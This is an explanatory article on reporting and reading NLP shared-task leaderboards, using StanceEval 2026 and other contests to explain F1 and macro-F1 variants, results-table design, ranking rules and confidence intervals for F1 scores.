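# Reporting and reading shared-task leaderboards: full results tables, small F1 gaps and per-category scores

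## What a shared-task leaderboard measures and what it is used to claim

In a shared task, teams run their systems on the same test set, and the organisers score the answers and publish a ranking, usually called a leaderboard. Shared tasks are common in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to analyse and produce human language. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) counted 67 of them at three major conferences in 2020 alone. Many rank systems by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. The leading scores are often less than one point apart on a 100-point scale. Teams still use a high place to show funding agencies that their research is excellent, according to *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks* (Parra Escartín,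 Reijers and colleagues, 2017).

### How a shared task runs

The organisers first collect texts and have human annotators assign the gold labels, against which every prediction is later judged right or wrong. The teams receive one portion of the labelled texts as training data, often with a smaller development set for tuning their settings. The organisers release the test texts without their labels so that nobody can tune a system to the answers. Each team runs its system on the test texts and sends in a file of predictions, which counts as one submission. The organisers score the submissions, and the teams can raise problems with the evaluation. Afterwards the teams describe their systems in short papers, and the organisers write an overview paper with the rankings.

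A shared task may have several tracks, each with its own test data and ranking. Some organisers also separate closed tracks, where teams may train only on the supplied data, from open tracks, where they may add their own. Parra Escartín and colleagues note that organisers do not necessarily check what outside data a team used and rely largely on trust.

StanceEval 2026, a contest in Arabic stance detection, is the example throughout. Stance detection is deciding whether a text's writer supports or opposes a given target, such as a policy. Stance differs from positive or negative tone, because a tweet can mock how a reform was carried out and still support the reform. In StanceEval, a system receives a tweet and a target and labels the tweet Favor, Against, or None. None is for tweets that express no clear stance or are unrelated to the target.

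*StanceEval 2026*, the overview paper by Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026), describes a contest designed to test systems on targets missing from the training data. The Track 1 training set held 3,502 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, digital transformation and women's empowerment, with another 619 for development. Its test set held 352 tweets about women driving, a new target closely related to women's empowerment. For Track 2, teams trained on the vaccine and digital transformation tweets and used the women's empowerment tweets for development. The test set held 644 tweets on two unrelated subjects, electric cars and the "trimester system", a Saudi reform that divided the school year into three terms. The label counts below are calculated from the percentages in the overview paper.

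| Test target | Track | Tweets | Favor | Against | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women Driving | 1 | 352 | 158 | 160 | 34 |
| Electric Cars | 2 | 332 | 145 | 117 | 70 |
| Trimester System | 2 | 312 | 71 | 219 | 22 |

The task website, StanceEval's *Stance Detection in Arabic Language* (2026), listed planned release dates of 16 May 2026 for the training data and scoring scripts, 20 July for the unlabelled test tweets and 30 July for the final results. It also listed the percentage of each label in the test data, with slightly different figures for the Trimester System, which work out to 69, 226 and 17 tweets.

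Eighty teams registered and 30 submitted predictions. Before ranking the teams, the organisers excluded entries from unregistered participants, systems that relied on hand-labelled test tweets, and repeated submissions meant to work out the hidden labels from the scores. That left 21 ranked teams in Track 1 and 13 in Track 2.

### How F1 became the usual score

F1 reached NLP through the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), a series of contests that a US Navy laboratory organised from 1987 with support from the defence research agency DARPA. Systems read military messages, and in later years news reports, and filled in a template with slots for details such as the event type, agent, time and place. Each group developed its system on sample messages, then ran it unchanged on new ones, and the organisers compared the output with an answer key prepared by hand (Grishman and Sundheim, *Message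 Understanding Conference*). The first MUC had no formal scoring. The two measures that the field still uses, recall and precision, were worked out at the second, in 1989. Recall is the share of the key's filled slots that the system filled correctly, and precision is the share of the slots the system filled that were correct.

Two numbers do not put systems in order, since one system may have the better recall and another the better precision. Researchers and programme managers wanted a single measure for ranking, and for MUC-4 in 1992 the organisers borrowed one from C. J. van Rijsbergen's work on information retrieval. With P for precision and R for recall, the F-measure is

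F = (β² + 1) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

where β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. F1 is the case β = 1, in which the two count equally. The formula then gives their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. Chinchor and Sundheim, in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, illustrate the effect with a system that has 50% recall and 50% precision and another that has 20% recall and 80% precision. The ordinary average is 50% for both, but F1 is 0.50 for the balanced system and 0.32 for the lopsided one. The organisers hoped this would stop developers from buying one kind of success with the other.

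They also decided that a slot left blank by both the system and the key should earn nothing. Otherwise, an immature system that leaves many slots blank because it has found nothing to put in them would get credit wherever the key was also blank. Chinchor and Sundheim report that on one MUC-4 test set, counting such blanks as correct in their error rate would have changed the rankings of all 17 systems. F1 also gives no credit for items a system correctly leaves out, because its formula has no term for them.

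By 1993 the two organisers had doubts about ranking systems by F-measure. People had begun to use it for much more than comparing systems, and it was displacing the precision and recall figures that showed where a system went wrong. For MUC-5 they made an error rate the official score and kept the F-measure as an unofficial one, and both scores produced the same rankings.

The Conference on Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) ran a shared task every year from 1999, and F1 was the main score in the 2000, 2001 and 2003 tasks. In *Introduction to the CoNLL-2000 Shared Task*, Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz (2000) reported precision, recall and F1 for splitting sentences into phrases, with F1 as the "target for optimization". They rejected the percentage of correctly tagged words because it tracked the recovery of whole phrases only loosely. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2001 Shared Task* (2001) used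 the same three measures and the same target. The 2003 task was to find the names of people, places and organisations. In *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003) sorted the results table by F1 and printed a margin of uncertainty beside each score. They noted that the best English system, at 88.76, was not significantly ahead of the runner-up, at 88.31.

### From a confusion matrix to F1

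All the scores in a task like StanceEval come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each combination of gold and predicted label occurs. The invented matrix below describes a system that labelled 100 tweets, with gold labels in the rows and predictions in the columns. Some authors swap the rows and columns.

| Gold label | Predicted Favor | Predicted Against | Predicted None | Support |
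|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor | 32 | 6 | 2 | 40 |
| Against | 4 | 45 | 1 | 50 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The support of a class is the number of gold items in it. The correct predictions lie on the diagonal, and there are 32 + 45 + 3 = 80 of them, so accuracy is 0.80.

For the class Favor, a true positive (TP) is a Favor tweet that the system labelled Favor, and there are 32. A false positive (FP) is a tweet of another class that the system labelled Favor. There are 4 + 4 = 8 of those, in the rest of the Favor column. A false negative (FN) is a Favor tweet that the system labelled as something else, and the rest of the Favor row holds 6 + 2 = 8. Then

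- precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 32/40 = 0.80
- recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 32/40 = 0.80
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 64/80 = 0.80

The last formula is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rewritten in counts. The same steps give the figures for the other classes.

| Class | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor | 32 | 8 | 8 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Against | 45 | 9 | 5 | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.865 |
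| None | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.375 |

There are several ways to turn three F1 scores into one. Micro-F1 pools the counts over all classes before applying the formula, which here gives 160 / (160 + 20 + 20) = 0.80, the same as the accuracy. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves that the two are always equal when every item has exactly one gold label and one prediction, because each mistake is then a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the class scores, (0.800 + 0.865 + 0.375) / 3 = 0.680, although another formula is also called macro-F1. The ten None tweets together count as much in this average as the fifty Against tweets, so the system's weakness on None lowers the score considerably.

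StanceEval ranks systems by F_avg2, a variant that averages the F1 scores for Favor and Against only. For the invented system it is (0.800 + 0.865) / 2 = 0.833. The None tweets still affect this score, because the seven that the system labelled Favor or Against are false positives for those classes. F_avg3 is the ordinary macro-F1 over all three labels. The same matrix therefore gives three correct scores: 0.80, 0.68 and 0.83. Opitz argues that no perfect metric can exist, because reducing a whole matrix to a single number must lose information.

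F1 also differs from accuracy in how each tweet affects the score. Accuracy is the mean of per-tweet scores, which are 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. A single tweet has no F1 of its own, and its effect on F1 depends on how the system labelled all the others. If the system had got one more tweet right, accuracy would rise by 0.010 whichever tweet it was. Correcting a None that the system had labelled Favor would raise macro-F1 by 0.035 and F_avg2 by 0.005, while correcting an Against that it had labelled Favor would raise macro-F1 by only 0.007 and F_avg2 by 0.010.

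For the same reason, F1 scores from two parts of a test set do not average to the score on the whole set. *Thakaa at StanceEval-2026* (Alamr, Alqaeri and Aldahlawi, 2026) reports F_avg2 scores of 88.75 on the electric car tweets and 95.23 on the Trimester System tweets for its Track 2 entry. The average of the two, weighted by the number of tweets, is 91.89, but the official score on all 644 tweets is 91.78. The difference of 0.11 is small, but differences of that size can decide a place on a crowded leaderboard. Because F1 scores do not average in this way, the textbook formula for the error of an average does not apply to them.

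### The StanceEval 2026 rankings

Albalawi and colleagues publish three scores for every ranked team. These are the top five in each track, ordered by F_avg2.

| Track 1 rank | Team | F_avg2 | Accuracy | F_avg3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | JLShen | 0.8994 | 0.8580 | 0.6646 |
| 2 | ZHR | 0.8960 | 0.8551 | 0.6862 |
| 3 | NAMAA | 0.8719 | 0.8153 | 0.6722 |
| 4 | Saigum | 0.8685 | 0.8210 | 0.6457 |
| 5 | HardStance | 0.8661 | 0.8267 | 0.6746 |

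| Track 2 rank | Team | F_avg2 | Accuracy | F_avg3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ZHR | 0.9400 | 0.9224 | 0.8792 |
| 2 | JLShen | 0.9357 | 0.9130 | 0.8670 |
| 3 | SRK AI Lab | 0.9192 | 0.8882 | 0.8374 |
| 4 | Thakaa | 0.9178 | 0.8882 | 0.8353 |
| 5 | AH-Translit | 0.9125 | 0.8820 | 0.8360 |

JLShen leads Track 1 by 0.0034 and ZHR leads Track 2 by 0.0043. Both are far above the organisers' best baseline, the language model Qwen 2.5 72B with a simple prompt and no examples, which scored 0.7366 in Track 1 and 0.7475 in Track 2. Scores were generally higher in Track 2, although its targets were supposed to be less familiar. The organisers suggest several possible reasons, including the lopsided opinion on the Trimester System, and warn that the two tracks are not a controlled test of how much a related training topic helps. A score of 0.94 in one track therefore cannot be compared directly with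 a score of 0.90 in the other.

### Four claims that readers draw from a ranking

The most modest claim to draw from the Track 1 table is that JLShen's submission scored higher than ZHR's on these 352 tweets. The table is enough to support this if the gold labels and the scoring script are sound. The order depends on the metric, though, and ZHR scored higher on F_avg3. The gold labels are also open to dispute. For the women driving tweets, the annotators' agreement on stance had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.479, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

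Most readers want to know whether JLShen's system would also score higher on new tweets of the same kind. The 352 tweets are a sample, and another 352 on the same subject would have given somewhat different scores. Answering the question therefore requires an estimate of how much the gap would vary from sample to sample, usually given as a confidence interval or a p-value. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were equally good.

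In a side experiment on 191 public tweets, Alamr and colleagues (the Thakaa team) found that showing a language model nine labelled tweets about women driving, instead of nine about other subjects, raised F_avg2 by 8.74 points (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 13.38). Even the low end of that interval is a clear improvement. The official StanceEval tables do not include confidence intervals, and gaps of 0.0034 and 0.0043 are small enough to need a formal test.

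Applying a score to new tweets "of the same kind" also assumes that the system would have the same information about them. In Track 2, Thakaa's system adjusted its final answers so that the number of Favor, Against and None labels matched the totals worked out from the task website. Nobody would know those totals for a new batch of tweets, so the score of 0.9178 may overstate how well the system would do on one. A confidence interval computed from the test tweets would not account for this.

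Saying that the method is better is a further claim. A system is what produced a particular submission, while a method is the general approach behind it, which could be used to build many systems. Comparing methods requires several runs of each with the same data and resources, and experiments that change one component at a time. A leaderboard row seldom provides this evidence. One team name can also refer to different methods. JLShen combined the votes of six language models in Track 1, but in Track 2 the team used one model with a short Arabic description of each target, and then reviewed some of the predictions.

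Outside data also makes scores harder to compare. Thakaa's Track 1 system looked up similar examples among 947 labelled tweets about women driving from another collection, and the team states that its result is not directly comparable with those of systems that used only the task's data. In Track 2, Thakaa's full system beat a simpler version by 0.30 points on the official test, but the team declines to credit any one component with the difference.

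The strongest claim is that a system is good enough for some purpose, or for some category of text. A ranking only compares systems, so the best of 21 may still fall short of what a user needs. Evidence for this claim has to include scores for the relevant category, on data from the setting where the system will be used, and some idea of how much harm each kind of mistake does. Speed and running costs may also matter, and leaderboards commonly omit them. Contestants have reason to put the score first. In a 2017 survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues, 66% of respondents leaned towards tuning their systems to the contest's metric rather than to any real application. StanceEval's metric leaves out the F1 for None, and the overview paper does not report that figure. A newspaper that wanted to separate opinions about women driving from plain news reports would care a great deal about it.

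## Writing the full results table

How readers can use a ranking depends on what the organisers put in the results table. The organisers make many of their choices before the contest opens, when they define the metric and write the program that computes it.

### The formula and the scorer

Readers can seldom recompute a score from the metric's name alone, so organisers also have to say what counts as a correct answer and how they handle awkward cases. Yu, Becker and colleagues (2026) do this well in *SemEval-2026 Task 3*. SemEval is a yearly series of shared tasks on the meaning of language. In one part of this task, systems paired each thing a review discusses with the opinion words about it, then rated how positive and how excited the opinion was, each on a scale from 1 to 9. The organisers scored the results with "continuous F1", which reduces the credit for a correct pair in proportion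 to the error in its ratings.

They also include a worked example with four predictions and three gold pairs. Two predictions match a gold pair, but their ratings are off, so they count as 0.875 and 0.5 of a true positive. Precision is 1.375/4 = 0.344, recall is 1.375/3 = 0.458, and continuous F1 is 0.393. Ordinary F1 would be 0.571. A team can run its own scorer on this example to check that it has the right formula.

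The awkward cases mostly involve division by zero. If a class has no gold items and a system never predicts it, its F1 is 0/0. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) sets such values to 0. *Overview of CHIP 2026 Shared Task 1* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 for a similar case. Systems in that task listed each patient's clinical signs from medical articles, and a system earned full marks for a patient if both its list and the gold list were empty. Either rule is reasonable, but switching from one to the other for a single class changes a three-class average by 0.333.

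The scoring program matters as much as the formula. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), systems answered short questions about everyday life in more than 30 pairings of language and culture. The scorer simplified the words, for example by removing accents or reducing them to their dictionary forms, and then looked for an exact match with the gold answers. One team, GUIR, had people check its Persian answers, and they rated the system 18 percentage points higher than the scorer had. An update to the software that finds dictionary forms could also change the scores while the systems stayed the same, so the table's caption should give the versions of the scorer and any word list it relies on. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, tied their task to the 23 June 2026 release of a standard vocabulary of clinical signs.

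### Two formulas called macro-F1

"Macro-F1" usually means the average of the classes' F1 scores. Some authors instead average the precision over all classes, average the recall over all classes, and take the F1 of those two averages. With P̄ for mean precision, R̄ for mean recall and n classes, the two formulas are

mean of class F1s = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1ₙ) / n

F1 of the means = 2 × P̄ × R̄ / (P̄ + R̄)

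Suppose a test set has 50 Favor tweets, 50 Against tweets and no None tweets. System X labels 35 Favor tweets and 35 Against tweets correctly. System Y leans heavily towards Against and labels 49 of the Against tweets correctly but only 20 of the Favor tweets.

| System | Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Favor | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| X | Against | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
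| Y | Favor | 0.952 | 0.400 | 0.563 |
| Y | Against | 0.620 | 0.980 | 0.760 |

System X scores 0.700 on both formulas. System Y ranks below X when the class F1s are averaged, with a mean of 0.662. But Y has a mean precision of 0.786 and a mean recall of 0.690, and the F1 of those two means is 0.735, which ranks it above X. Y's low recall on Favor lowers its F1 for that class, however high the precision is. Averaging precision and recall over the classes first hides this, because the high recall on Against offsets the low recall on Favor.

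Opitz and Burst prove that the F1 of mean precision and mean recall is never lower than the mean of the class F1s. The two are equal only when precision equals recall in every class. The difference can get arbitrarily close to 0.5 if the number of classes is even, and to a slightly lower limit if it is odd (0.444 for three classes). In one of their examples, a system labels 200 of 10,200 items correctly because it puts nearly all of a large class into a small one. The mean of its class F1s is 0.020, and the F1 of its means is 0.505.

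Few teams will submit a system that bad, but in simulations with mildly unequal classes, Opitz and Burst found that the two formulas still differed by up to about two points on a 100-point scale. That is more than four times the gap between first and second place in either StanceEval track. They recommend the mean of class F1s, because the other formula gives higher scores to systems with lopsided errors, and they ask authors to at least say which formula they used.

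This confusion affected a team that Opitz quotes from a SemEval-2023 task on recognising the human values behind arguments. The team trained and tuned its system with a different macro-F1 from the official one, not knowing that the organisers used the F1 of the means, which is calculated from average precision and recall.

Other names are also ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues use "macro-F1" for an average over patients instead of classes. Gowda, You and colleagues (2021), in *Macro-Average*, use "micro-F1" for an average of class F1s weighted by how common each class is, whereas the usual micro-F1 pools the counts. Readers can sometimes work out from the table which formula was used. If the organisers print mean precision and mean recall beside a macro-F1, and the harmonic mean of those two does not match the macro-F1, the score is probably the mean of class F1s.

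### Giving a reason for the metric

Opitz examined 42 overview papers on SemEval classification tasks from a five-year period. Only 23.8% gave a formula for the metric. Opitz reports that 10.9% gave a sensible argument for their choice of metric, but this is probably a misprint for 11.9% (five papers), since no whole number of papers out of 42 comes to 10.9%. Another 14.3% gave a weak argument, such as that the classes were imbalanced, without explaining how the metric would handle that. The remaining 73.8% gave no argument or a stock phrase like "As is standard".

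A better argument is based on the mix of classes expected in use. Macro recall, the plain average of the classes' recall scores, does not depend on this mix because each recall is computed within one class, but macro-F1 does. Take a system that correctly labels 15 of 25 items in one class and 10 of 15 in the other. If the second class doubles in size and recall on each class stays the same, macro recall stays at 0.633, while the mean of the class F1s rises from 0.619 to 0.633. Organisers who expect the mix to change therefore have a reason to prefer macro recall, while those who expect it to match the test set may want accuracy.

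Opitz also shows how much can depend on the choice of metric. In a SemEval-2017 task, 37 systems labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and the organisers ranked the systems by macro recall. Opitz rescored them with other metrics. The scores below, in percent, are for six of the top eight systems, identified by Opitz's letters.

| System | Official rank | Macro recall | Accuracy | Mean of class F1s | F1 of the means | Best and worst class recall |
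|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 68.1 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 82.9 and 51.2 |
| B | 1 | 68.1 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 87.8 and 51.4 |
| C | 3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 66.0 | 66.9 | 81.7 and 56.0 |
| D | 4 | 67.4 | 65.2 | 65.1 | 66.1 | 80.3 and 54.2 |
| E | 5 | 66.9 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 69.8 and 64.0 |
| H | 8 | 64.5 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 63.8 | 65.3 and 63.6 |

System E came fifth but has the highest accuracy of the eight. Its recall also varies much less across classes than that of the four systems above it, with a spread of 5.8 points against 36.4 for system B. (System H, in eighth place, varies even less, but its averages are lower.) Opitz suggests that E may be the better choice when nobody knows what mix of tweets to expect. This argument is about the worst case, where the new tweets come mostly from the class on which B has a recall of 51.4 and E would do far better. B would do much better than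 E on tweets from B's best class.

The two kinds of macro-F1 also give different results here. B, C and E tie at 66.0 on the mean of class F1s, but B leads E by 1.7 points on the F1 of mean precision and mean recall.

### Which rows to print

A full table has a row for every ranked team. Zhu and colleagues print only the top ten and the organisers' baseline, although 43 teams beat the baseline. The tenth team scored 0.6987 and the baseline 0.6552, so the other 33 teams scored between them. Someone who later scores 0.68 on the same test set can tell only that they would have placed between 11th and 44th. Readers also cannot tell whether the leading teams' methods were common among lower-ranked teams, in which case those methods might not explain the leaders' success.

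Organisers also differ on whether to list teams that never describe their systems. Yu and colleagues leave them out of the tables. Ousidhoum and colleagues include them without a rank, which takes a few more lines but shows the results more accurately. One such team, qinchihongye, averaged 58.3% on the new short-answer questions, well above the 55.1% of the team ranked second.

The same treatment suits excluded and late entries. An unranked row should give the reason, because some excluded scores are still informative. Among the entries that StanceEval excluded, an unregistered team's score may still tell readers how well its method works, but a score obtained with hand-labelled test tweets does not. Late entries should be marked because the gold labels may already have been public when they were submitted. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes a contest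 whose organisers released the test labels after it ended and left the submission page open.

A results table should list baselines among the teams, in order of score. The winner of the short-answer track in SemEval-2026 Task 7, king001, looked up relevant cultural facts for each question and passed them to the language model GPT-5.2-chat. The team averaged 59.5% on the new questions, the same as the organisers' baseline, which used the older model GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. Without the baseline row, a reader might credit the look-up step for a score that a simple prompt also achieved.

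A baseline also helps to compare two test sets. In CHIP 2026 the best score fell from 0.8071 on the development set to 0.7389 on the final test set. The baseline, which the organisers had not tuned on the task's data, fell by about the same amount, from 0.7251 to 0.6552. The best score therefore probably fell because the final test set was harder, not because teams had tuned their systems too closely to the development set.

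The order of tied rows may affect how often the systems' papers are cited. Systems A and B tied for first place in the SemEval-2017 task, and B did better on most other metrics. The organisers listed A first, and when Opitz looked up the papers, A's had 555 citations and B's had 271. Opitz only speculates that the order contributed, and one paper might attract more citations for many other reasons. Listing ties alphabetically, and saying so, would at least remove the order as a possible reason.

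### Which columns to print

Where precision and recall can differ, the results table should report both alongside F1. An F1 of 0.70 can come from precision and recall of 0.70 each, or from precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.57. For the clinical signs in CHIP 2026, a system with the second pair of scores misses many of a patient's signs but rarely adds a false one, so a doctor would use it differently from a system with the first pair. Zhu and colleagues define precision and recall but report only F1.

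A second metric shows how far the order depends on the official one. By F_avg3, which counts None as well as Favor and Against, JLShen would drop from first to fourth among the top five teams of StanceEval's Track 1, behind ZHR, HardStance and NAMAA. If the official score combines several others, each of them needs a column. The CHIP score is the average of four F1 scores, two for finding clinical signs in an article and two for assigning them to the right patient. The ninth-place team would be fifth of the printed ten on the assignment scores alone, which would matter to a hospital that already has a good tool for finding the signs. Per-class columns and a confidence interval beside each score are useful for similar reasons.

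The number of submissions matters because a team that tries many versions on the test set can keep the one that scored best by chance. Yu and colleagues allowed up to four runs in the final phase, hid the leaderboard and counted the last run, while the CHIP organisers allowed three runs a day. The third-placed team at CHIP reported that repeated rounds of correction raised its score from 0.6981, which would have put it in about tenth place, to 0.7169. The gain may be entirely genuine, but readers could judge it more confidently if the table showed how many runs each team made.

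A resources column should name the main models and any outside data. In SemEval-2026 Task 7, the team FLANS averaged 24.5% on the new short-answer questions with small open models, while king001 averaged 59.5% with GPT-5.2-chat. Much of that gap may come from the models rather than what the teams built around them. CHIP made its entries easier to compare by limiting each model to 10 billion parameters and banning outside data with hand-labelled clinical signs.

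A system's use of extra resources does not show that they helped. Opt-ICL, which won LeWiDi-2025, trained its model on more than 40 other datasets, but in the team's own tests this improved results on only one of the contest's four datasets.

### A column for each language or dataset

When a track covers several test sets, the average can hide a problem that separate columns would show. Yu and colleagues list the two best teams for each language and domain in the main text and give the scores of every team with a system paper in an appendix.

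The per-language tables for SemEval-2026 Task 7 show why this is worth the space. Part of the test came from BLEnD, a question set public since 2024, and part was new. The table below gives some of the short-answer scores in percent.

| System | Amharic, Ethiopia (public) | Hausa, Nigeria (public) | Mandarin, China (public) | Average on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king001 | 97.8 | 94.2 | 100 | 59.5 |
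| K-NLPers | 50.6 | 40.8 | 78.0 | 55.1 |
| GUIR | 25.2 | 36.0 | 71.4 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4.1 baseline | 35.4 | 32.4 | 74.2 | 59.5 |

On the public questions, king001 scored between 93.6% and 100% in every column and averaged 98.6%. The unranked team qinchihongye scored almost the same, and everyone else in the table was far behind. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect data contamination, meaning that the answers were already in the models' training data. They consider it plausible that the makers of Gemini and GPT-5 trained them on the public questions.

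The drop on the new questions strongly suggests that the public answers had reached the system, but it does not show how. King001 also retrieved documents from a knowledge base, and a copy of the answers there would have produced the same pattern.

In response, the organisers reported results on the new questions in the main text and moved results on the old ones to an appendix. If they had published only the overall average, which mixes the two, king001 would have appeared to lead K-NLPers by about 23 points (78.77 to 55.75), but its lead on the new questions is 4.4 points.

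### How many decimals to print

StanceEval's organisers report scores to four decimal places. With two, JLShen and ZHR would both have an F_avg2 of 0.90 in Track 1, and readers could not see from the table why one ranks above the other. More decimals also let readers calculate the number of correct labels. JLShen's accuracy of 0.8580 on 352 tweets means 302 correct labels, one more than ZHR, whose accuracy is 0.8551.

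Long decimals also make tiny differences look meaningful. On the Chinese laptop reviews in SemEval-2026 Task 3, the team PALI beat PAI by 0.5308 to 0.5306 in continuous F1. Three or four decimals are sensible in a printed table if nobody takes the last one as evidence that one system is better. Organisers should compute averages and ranks from the unrounded scores, because rounding first can create or break a tie.

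The table should also show whether higher or lower scores are better. Yu and colleagues use F1 for some subtasks and an error measure for others, so the best system has the highest number in one table and the lowest in the next.

### Teams that miss some tracks

Many teams enter only some of the tracks, so an overall ranking needs a rule for missing results. LeWiDi-2025 tested how well systems could predict disagreement among human annotators, using four datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference. When a team skipped a dataset, Leonardelli and colleagues gave it the result of a random-guess baseline. They ranked the teams on each dataset, allowing ties, and ordered them overall by average rank.

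In the task of predicting how the annotators' labels were distributed, the team Uncertain Mis(Takes) entered only the inference dataset and tied for first place on it. With the random baseline's ranks filled in for the other three datasets, its ranks were 11, 11, 7 and 1, an average of 7.5. This placed the team ninth overall, just below a baseline that always predicts the most frequent answer in the training data. That baseline's average rank was 7.25.

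The rule suits this contest, whose organisers wanted methods to work across all four datasets. It also stops a team from protecting its average by skipping datasets it finds hard. But the team's ninth place is almost no evidence of its method's quality. The organisers mark the filled cells, so a careful reader can see why the team placed ninth.

An alternative is to average only the scores that a team has. Ousidhoum and colleagues do this for the multiple-choice track, where FLANS averages 81.84% over three regions and LocuPrompt 78.81% over all fourteen. These averages are not comparable because they come from different sets of questions. The printed ranks do not follow the averages, and FLANS is ranked below LocuPrompt. It is fairer to rank only the teams that entered everything and list the others under the tracks they entered.

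A blank cell and a zero should also mean different things. In one subtask of SemEval-2026 Task 3, the team ALPS-Lab scored 0.0000 on the English restaurant reviews. In a harder subtask, which requires the same information and more, it scored 0.6202 on the same reviews. The zero probably comes from a faulty file, and a note in the table would keep readers from thinking the method failed.

### Combining tracks into one rank

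Organisers who want a single winner usually average either the scores or the ranks, and the choice can decide who wins. Yu and colleagues publish no combined ranking, but their scores for the Russian and Tatar restaurant reviews can illustrate this. The table gives continuous F1 for five teams, with their ranks among all the teams listed in the paper in brackets.

| Team | Russian | Tatar | Mean score | Mean rank |
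|---|---|---|---|---|
| nchellwig | 0.5640 (4) | 0.5119 (1) | 0.5380 | 2.5 |
| PAI | 0.5793 (1) | 0.4908 (3) | 0.5351 | 2.0 |
| Takoyaki | 0.5564 (5) | 0.5092 (2) | 0.5328 | 3.5 |
| TeleAI | 0.5736 (2) | 0.4863 (4) | 0.5300 | 3.0 |
| PALI | 0.5724 (3) | 0.4828 (6) | 0.5276 | 4.5 |

The nchellwig team wins on mean score because its lead over PAI in Tatar is larger than its deficit in Russian. PAI wins on mean rank, however, because two other teams, TeleAI and PALI, happen to fall between them in Russian.

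Mean ranks therefore depend on which other teams take part. If TeleAI and PALI had not taken part, nchellwig would have come second in Russian and first in Tatar, for a mean rank of 1.5. PAI's mean rank would have stayed at 2.0, so nchellwig would have won by both methods even though no scores had changed.

Averaging scores avoids this, but it gives the most influence to the track where scores are most spread out, which may simply be the one with the oddest data. It also requires scores on a common scale. LeWiDi-2025 used different distance measures for different datasets, some without a common upper limit, so a plain average would have had little meaning and ranks were the safer choice.

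Weighting the tracks equally assumes that they are equally important and provide separate evidence. The Tatar reviews are translations of the Russian ones, so a score combining the two partly counts the same reviews twice.

In StanceEval, JLShen and ZHR each won one track and came second in the other, so both have a mean rank of 1.5. Their mean F_avg2 scores are 0.9176 and 0.9180. An overall win would have depended on a difference of less than 0.0005 and on the decision to average scores instead of ranks. Organisers who want a combined rank should publish the rule before the first submission, when nobody knows which team it will favour.

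## How uncertain a single F1 score is

The F1 score in a results table estimates the system's score on the population, meaning all the texts the organisers might have drawn their test set from. Its likely error depends mostly on how many relevant items the test set has and whether they are independent of each other.

### What the score is an estimate of

The population depends on how the organisers found their texts. For the StanceEval test data on women driving, Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026, *Mawqif-XT*) searched X (formerly Twitter) for Arabic hashtags such as "you will not drive" and "the king supports women driving", which returned 8,450 tweets from January 2016 to November 2025. They removed duplicates, advertisements and posts by news accounts, then inspected a random sample of 500 tweets and kept 352.

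An F1 score on these tweets estimates a system's score on all tweets that would have passed the same search and filters. It is little evidence of how the system would do on discussions of women driving that don't use those hashtags, or on news reports, which the organisers tried to leave out. The population for the Trimester System is narrower still, because all those tweets date from 20 January to 8 February 2023. A confidence interval computed from them cannot show how well a system would score on tweets from the same debate a year later.

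### A formula for one class

The F1 score for a single class depends only on the items that belong to the class or that the system put there. Their number is v = TP + FP + FN. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, start from the share of these items that the system got right, F* = TP/v. This is an ordinary proportion, so if the items are independent, its variance is F*(1 − F*)/v. F1 can be calculated directly from it:

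F1 = 2F* / (1 + F*)

The delta method converts the variance of F* into an approximate variance for F1. Over a short range the curve relating the two is nearly a straight line, so a small error in F* produces an error in F1 that is larger or smaller by the slope of the curve. The slope is 2/(1 + F*)², and the variance changes by the square of the slope:

variance of F1 ≈ [2 / (1 + F*)²]² × F*(1 − F*) / v = F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)² / (2v)

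The last step replaces F* with F1/(2 − F1). The standard error is the square root of the variance, and an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

In StanceEval's Track 1, 158 of the 352 test tweets have the gold label Favor. Suppose that a system finds 142 of them, misses 16, and wrongly labels 16 other tweets Favor. Its F1 for the class is 0.90 and v is 174, so the standard error is

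√(0.90 × 0.10 × 1.10² / 348) = 0.018

or 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. The 95% interval runs from 0.864 to 0.934. Readers of a published table seldom know the three counts, but if precision and recall are about equal, v is close to the support times (2 − F1). Here that is 158 × 1.10 = 174, so the F1 and the support are enough for a rough error.

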